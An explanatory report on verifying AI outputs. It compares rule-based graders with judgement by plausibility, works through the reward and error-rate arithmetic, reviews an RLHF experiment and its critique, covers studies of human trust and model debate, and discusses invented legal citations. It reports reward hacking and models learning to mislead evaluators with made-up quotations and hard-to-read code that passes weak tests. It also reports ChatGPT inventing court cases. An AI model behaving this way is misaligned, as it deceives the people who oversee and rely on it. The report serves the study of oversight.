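# Grading AI outputs by explicit rules or by how convincing they sound: verification methods and their limits

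## What it means to grade an answer by rule or by how it reads

Anyone who tests, trains or uses an AI system has to decide whether its outputs are good enough to accept. A grader is the person, program or AI model that makes this decision. Some graders apply an explicit rule, such as whether a number matches the known answer. Others judge plausibility, meaning how correct an output seems from its fluency, confidence, length and form, whether or not it is correct. Developers use graders' verdicts to compare models, pick one answer out of many and train new models, so a grader's mistakes affect more than the answer being graded.

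Suppose two answers are given to the question of how many Ds are in the word DEEPSEEK. One spells the word out, goes through it letter by letter in complete sentences, and concludes that there are two. The other is just "1". A reader in a hurry would probably prefer the long answer because it seems to show its work, but a program that compares the final number with the true count accepts only "1". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered this question with "2" or "3" in all ten trials.

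Anyone can check a letter count by counting, but some answers can't be checked by rereading them. Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title that sounds like a computer science dissertation, with a university and a year: Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005, and MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year. A reader could check the answers in a library catalogue in a minute.

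### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It learns these probabilities by training to predict a very large body of existing writing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should still generate some falsehoods, even under ideal conditions.

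A model learns spelling and grammar thoroughly because their patterns recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. The 364 wrong dates fit the sentence exactly as well as the right one. Kalai and colleagues show that a model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid if used as a classifier. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.

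Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate this likelihood, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that incorrect responses are longer than correct ones for nearly every model tested, and *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports the same for every set of tasks it covers. This is partly because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more wrong ones.

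A smaller experiment had more worrying results. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals fifteen pieces of model reasoning to judge, seven of which ended in a planted wrong conclusion. The steps before the conclusion were left intact, so a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. Participants judged correct outputs correctly about 71–81% of the time, depending on length, but wrong outputs only 25–54% of the time. These figures are imprecise because there were only 24 participants, but the 95% confidence intervals for short and long wrong outputs both lie entirely below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

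### What training does with a grader's score

In reinforcement learning the grader helps to shape the model itself. The model produces several answers to a question, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The score is the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out the arithmetic of a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

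$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the grader gives two of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets roughly +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

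Correctness affects this calculation only through the reward. A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one, so the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises this way without its work getting better. The harm from a grader's errors depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger them.

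### The kinds of grader

Graders differ most in what they compare an output with.

| Grader | What it compares the output with | How a wrong output can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | An answer key: it extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals the reference | Faulty reasoning lands on the right final answer |
| Unit tests | Expected results: each test runs the code on a chosen input | The bug appears only on inputs that no test covers |
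| Proof assistant, such as Lean | A formal statement, written in the assistant's own language, and the rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the claim people meant |
| Rubric | A list of written criteria, usually weighted | The list omits something that matters |
| Model judge | A reference answer if it has one, otherwise a solution of its own or a general impression | The judge shares the mistake, or the output reads well |
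| Human reader | What the person knows or looks up, otherwise an impression | The output reads well |

Answer checkers, unit tests and proof assistants all apply fixed rules, and this report calls all three checkers. They differ in how much they check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes unit tests as a black-box check that is less comprehensive than a proof checker and can pass incorrect code or fail correct code. In a proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof as a whole, so every step is checked.

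Grading by rubric falls between grading by rule and grading by impression, because the criteria are explicit but a language model usually decides whether an answer meets them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that adds the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights. If two desirable criteria have weights of 5 and 3 and one undesirable criterion has a weight of 4, an answer that meets only the first desirable criterion and avoids the undesirable one scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. A blank page would score 4/12, or about 0.33, for avoiding the undesirable one.

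A model judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares its solution with the answer it is grading. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that when judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Verdicts can also depend on things unrelated to the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites several studies in which single judges favoured answers for their position or length, and changed their verdicts from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends rule-based graders wherever possible, model judges where necessary, and human readers for occasional validation.

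### What an acceptance is worth

A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right, $a$ the false-positive rate (the fraction of wrong outputs that the grader accepts) and $b$ the false-negative rate (the fraction of correct outputs that it rejects). The accepted pile then contains right answers in proportion $p(1-b)$ and wrong ones in proportion $(1-p)a$, and the share of accepted answers that are right is

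$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

Suppose a grader with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ checks a thousand answers to fairly easy problems, where $p = 0.6$. It accepts 540 of the 600 right answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 87% of the answers it accepts are right. On a thousand answers to hard problems, where $p = 0.05$, it accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 19% of the answers it accepts are right. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but on hard problems there are many more wrong answers for it to accept.

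Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by $(1-b)/a$, which here is 4.5, whatever the problem. An accepted answer is therefore probably right if the odds started at 3 to 2, but probably wrong if they started at 1 to 19. On hard problems, reducing false positives deserves most of the attention. Eliminating false negatives would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 19% to only 21%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.01 would raise it to 83%.

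If the draws for a given problem are independent, redrawing until an answer passes makes it more likely that something is accepted, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right, because earlier rejections don't affect later draws. At $p = 0.05$, the example grader accepts a single draw 23.5% of the time and at least one of ten draws 93% of the time, but the accepted answer is right only 19% of the time in both cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) drew attention to this ceiling on accuracy, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves an exact formula for how success approaches it. With a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof, $a$ is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and redrawing makes sense.

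Across a mixed set of problems, later acceptances are more often false, which is a worse problem than the ceiling. Easy problems yield an accepted answer within a few tries and drop out, so late acceptances come mostly from hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming tasks. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they treated computation as free.

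Adding a second grader would work better if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both graders had the rates above and both had to accept an answer, the odds would be multiplied by 4.5 twice, and the share on hard problems would rise from 19% with one grader to about 52%. But real graders tend to wrongly accept the same answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a standard set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one gained essentially nothing on those problems but up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions, so the value of extra opinions has to be measured case by case.

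A grader's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had one model judge mathematics solutions from others. It caught 0.68 of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 0.17 of those from a stronger one. The stronger model made its mistakes early and reasoned consistently from them, so there were fewer contradictions to notice. A catch rate of 0.17 means $a = 0.83$, so even if the judge accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.2.

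### Three places where a grader can fail

A verdict can be bad because the answer key or specification is wrong, because the checking program is faulty, or because the check doesn't measure what people want. Anthropic's guide contains real examples of each.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the instructions for several tasks in its own benchmark were to reach a stated score, while the grading required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost marks and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. The scoring code worked as written, but the specification was faulty, so someone had to compare the instructions with the pass condition to find the error.

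The checking program can be at fault even when the task and the answer key are sound. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", which was too strict a comparison. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this benchmark. It scored 95% after a researcher had found this and other problems and the model had run with a less restrictive set of tools around it. Because the tools also changed, the whole rise can't be attributed to grading. Faults of this sort are the easiest to find in advance, by writing a known correct answer in several forms and seeing which ones the program rejects.

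It is harder to make the check match the goal. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a grader that reads only that message will accept it even if no reservation exists. Looking for the reservation in the airline's database is a better check, but it would still pass a booking for the wrong day unless it also compared the date. A mismatch between the check and the goal can also produce false negatives. In one flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, and no checking program can decide whether the test should serve the airline or the customer.

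Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction for rubrics and model judges, noting that a more accurate judge corrects wrong verdicts but does not fix badly chosen criteria. Errors are also easier to notice when the grader wrongly rejects answers than when it wrongly accepts them. Anthropic treats a pass rate of zero over many attempts as a sign of a broken task more often than of an incapable model, so wrongful rejections at least produce a suspiciously low score. Wrongful acceptances make the score look good, and finding them usually means reading outputs that have already passed.

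## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

People who grade answers in a hurry accept some wrong ones because they read well, so a model trained on those verdicts might learn to produce more answers of this kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People judge a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. Its predictions then serve as the reward, because paying people to read every answer would be too expensive.

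The two models in the experiment had about seven billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts. They were small even in 2024 and far less capable than today's models, so the percentages below are out of date. The design is still useful because it compares people's verdicts with the truth both before and after training.

### Correctness, approval and reward

Each answer in the experiment could get three scores. Correctness was determined by the benchmark's answer key or tests. Human approval was the verdict of a person working under a time limit. The training reward was an automatic stand-in for human approval, and training directly raised only this score. If people share the stand-in's weaknesses, their approval should rise with the reward, whether or not correctness does.

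One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's unit tests for its problem, an average of 34.

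For the reading questions, the researchers trained two reward models and ran the experiment once with each. They trained one on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, using judgements collected in an earlier study of debate. They trained the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, their evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators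 judging the same program. The full test suite, which measured whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts.

The team hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, selected from 20 in the same way, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators stated their confidence that the answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model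 before or after RLHF.

Correctness barely moved in any of the three runs, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
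| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the QuALITY reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Approval in that run rose by only 6 percentage points, which would have looked like a modest improvement to a developer who tracked nothing else. The false-positive rate rose by 24 points, and the gap between the two increases suggests that evaluators also became less willing to accept right answers.

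Training with the Chatbot Arena reward therefore made an approval weaker evidence that an answer was right. By the formula in the previous section, an approval could multiply the odds of a right answer by at most about 2.1 before training and at most about 1.4 afterwards.

### How the wrong answers changed

The untrained model was bad at defending wrong answers. It would begin by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, or offer irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently for one option, and the gaps in its logic were harder to spot. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. When asked about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of figures about research spending and economic returns. The evaluator agreed, explaining that "statement and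 statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases the model quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

The programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, people with 25, 50 and 100 ruble notes queue for 25-ruble tickets, and the program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can sell each of them a ticket and give change. The untrained model's program referred to positions before the start of the queue, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it checked those positions first. The evaluator found nothing suspicious in the code, wrote five tests, which all passed, and accepted the program.

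The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed every test the evaluator wrote, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test.

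The training reward came from a fixed rule rather than anyone's impression of the programs, and the false-positive rate still rose by 18.3 percentage points. The rule tested programs on two easy inputs, and the evaluators' own tests were also few and easy, so programs that passed one set of tests tended to pass the other. An explicit check that covers so little can be as easy to exploit as an impression, and real coding benchmarks have also had limited test suites.

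Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs without a human reader. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it had scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the programs from this experiment, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing.

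The team then trained the models again with true correctness as the reward, using the answer key for the reading questions and all the APPS tests for the programs. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the stand-in rewards. This is the experiment's most direct comparison between the two ways of grading, because the researchers changed the reward while keeping the task and the training method the same.

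Approval rose only slightly in these runs, or fell. The answer key scored only the chosen option, so the training did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure, which counted as disapproval. Grading by the key therefore produced more right answers without helping evaluators recognise them. When the outputs were programs, which had no separate argument, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

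### Objections to the experiment

The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. They used the full three minutes and must have relied heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers. But they had the same limit for both versions of the model, so the limit alone can't explain why the trained version misled them more often. Wen and colleagues defend short limits as realistic, since people who give feedback on websites may spend only a minute on it.

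Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The averages also don't come from just a few gullible people. With the two reading rewards, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, as did nine of the ten programmers. The evidence is weakest for the programs, where the test on ten people only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

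*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a more serious objection, which concerns the training itself. The experiment's code never gave the passage to the reward models for the reading task, so they scored arguments about a story without having its text. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages for the paper and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. It could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so more persuasive arguments were almost the only way to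 raise the reward.

They then repaired the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both models the whole passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in this run.

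Their control run doesn't quite support that. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness didn't return. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped remove it, and the researchers couldn't afford the runs that would have separated their effects. They also repaired only one of the three setups and recruited no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether the repaired model misleads people.

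The programming run had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have favoured dense code, which could partly explain why the model's programs were harder to read after training. Chandna and his co-authors say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

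That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they designed the reward models to be flawed because people with little time can't check a long text either. They add that popular training software routinely shortens inputs. Their critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as a standard pipeline.

The critics seem right about the pipeline. A developer who noticed that the reward model wasn't getting the evidence would fix it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products. The experiment is still useful for comparing ways of grading, because the missing passages turned the reading reward into an almost pure measure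 of plausibility, and the model trained on it became better at passing off wrong answers as right. This happened much less in the run that used the answer key, which had the same task and the same human evaluators.

### What readers respond to

Other researchers have varied what readers see instead of how models are trained. Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations raised people's confidence, also measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers ranked such pairs correctly 75–78% of the time. Readers therefore missed most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

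Longer explanations didn't help. Readers ranked 54% of pairs correctly when the explanations were long and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could well be chance. The phrase itself had a strong effect. When the researchers selected cases where the stated confidence matched the model's own probability, readers' estimates came closer to the truth, but the answers they chose didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subject to make good use of their doubts.

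Some features of an answer do help people notice errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer, and whether it gave clickable sources, and every participant saw all eight combinations.

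Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. This last evidence is weaker, because the contradictions occurred naturally in the models' text rather than being assigned at random. Still, it helps explain Wen and colleagues' result, because self-contradiction, which readers had been using as a warning sign, was one of the faults that their training removed.

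In a smaller experiment from May 2026, readers had almost no way to check the answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group something different alongside the problem.

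| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The wrong-answer column can be calculated from the other two, since half of the answers were right. Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results are more favorable to explanations than that. Compared with the bare answer, both kinds of text raised acceptance of right answers by 14 or 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. False trust, which the paper measures as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people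 who saw only the answer, at 47.3%. Each acceptance rate is based on about a hundred verdicts, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance. The last row is the most interesting, because people who saw a text that argued both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser after a few mistakes. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed to say false things. For the first four questions, the assigned answers were all correct for some participants and all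 wrong for others. On the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, a model that had been right four times persuaded them 95% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times still persuaded them 61% of the time. The students had been unsure about these questions. Across all groups, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no feedback, and the model's record made no difference. The model persuaded them 90% of the time after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

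The third experiment, with 420 students, was harder because the model argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, the model persuaded students 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded them 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Students could adjust their trust only if they were told the right answers, which people usually don't have when they ask a model for help.

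The students did respond to the quality of an argument, however. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, on questions where they had also felt confident, students without feedback came to agree with the model 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. When a one-line hint replaced the conversation, the right answer lost this advantage. So an argument can help a reader who already knows something about the subject, but it didn't help on the questions where students were least sure, which are the ones where people would most want help.

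The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The model persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, and humans did so in 65%. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The gap between truth and falsehood looks narrower for the model, but the study was too small to establish this. The model's messages were also about four times as long. In all these conversations, the model was instructed to persuade, so the rates don't apply to an ordinary assistant that is trying to be right. They do show that a reader's impression gives little protection against a fluent adviser that is wrong.

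### Debate between two models

If one persuasive speaker can mislead a reader, adding a second to argue the other side might help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY questions about stories the judges never saw. In a debate, two copies of a model that could see the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and each could respond to the other's earlier arguments. The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was right half of the time, while the judge or a stand-in asked it questions. They capped every transcript at 900 words in total, partly because model judges tend to favour longer text.

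Human judges picked the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Model judges did so 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. Letting the human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. Judges were also fairly good at knowing when a debate had made the right answer clear. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

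Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive. A model wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to win over a judge. With a single adviser, more of this selection made model judges less accurate, because it helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate. The single-adviser result resembles that of Wen and colleagues, whose training also favoured whatever argument a grader would accept, with nobody arguing back. An opponent who can see the text can quote it against a false claim, which seems to be easier than defending the claim. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

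The two-sided explanations in the study by Palod and colleagues are a simple version of the same idea, and their result is also encouraging. But Khan and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which one or two turns of debate, written by people, didn't help readers answer hard comprehension questions. In their own experiment, the debaters had already been through RLHF, which tends to make models more honest, and the researchers selected persuasive arguments without training the models to win. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Their judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't seen the story, and a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning might be harder to help.

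These debates also contained an explicit check. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The program couldn't tell whether a quotation was relevant or fair, but it stopped debaters from passing off invented ones as real. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with such a tool. They point out that without it, a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who hasn't seen the text couldn't tell.

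## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers normally support a claim about the law by citing an earlier court decision. The citation gives the case's name and where to find it. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of the US federal appeals courts. Anyone can check a legal brief's citations by looking them up. Even so, courts have now dealt with more than two thousand cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had made up.

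### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and they needed court decisions to support this argument.

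In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel described how two lawyers filed a brief that cited invented decisions. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it for an argument, then for cases, then for more cases, and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammatical errors but hadn't looked up any of the cases.

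The invented decisions looked real. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, a page in the Federal Reporter and the names of three real appeals judges, and it discussed exactly the question that Mata's lawyers needed answered. But it begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the claim of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It ends without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

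Exposing the cases took no legal skill. Avianca's lawyers tried to look them up, couldn't find most of them, and told the court so two weeks after the filing. The court also searched for them, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts, which had also come from ChatGPT. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that no one by that name had been a party to a case there since its electronic records began in 2010.

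Schwartz had run the right check himself by entering the *Varghese* citation on a website that displays decisions, and he found nothing. It is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before the first filing or only before he submitted the excerpts. He told himself that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

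Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### How common these filings are

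Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated, or invented, by AI. He leaves out mere allegations but, at his discretion, includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used. The database listed 2,334 decisions on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Eleven months earlier it listed 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

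The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert counts 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures will probably rise, though. The database grew by about 1,620 cases over those eleven months, while the quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases late.

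Most of the people involved aren't lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. These figures don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the visible cases are only those where someone got caught and the court reported it.

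The errors have also become harder to spot. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, partly because the lawyer had been evasive about using AI.

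### Checking a citation in three steps

Someone who wants to check a citation has to answer three questions, and they differ in how much a program can do.

| Question | What the check needs | What can settle it | How a bad citation can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A database of decisions | A program | The volume and page are real but belong to another case |
| Does the quoted passage appear in it? | The full text of the decision | A program, for exact quotations | The writer paraphrases instead of quoting |
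| Does the case support the claim? | The decision and an understanding of the claim | A careful reader | The reader trusts a summary of the case |

Free programs exist for the first step. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes one from the non-profit Free Law Project that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Such a program has to compare names as well as numbers. The page given for *Varghese* belongs to a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, so a program that checked only whether the page existed would have accepted the citation. A real decision can also be missing from a database, so Schwartz's excuse wasn't absurd in itself. But a failed lookup is a reason to try another source, and the court clerk could have told him whether the case existed.

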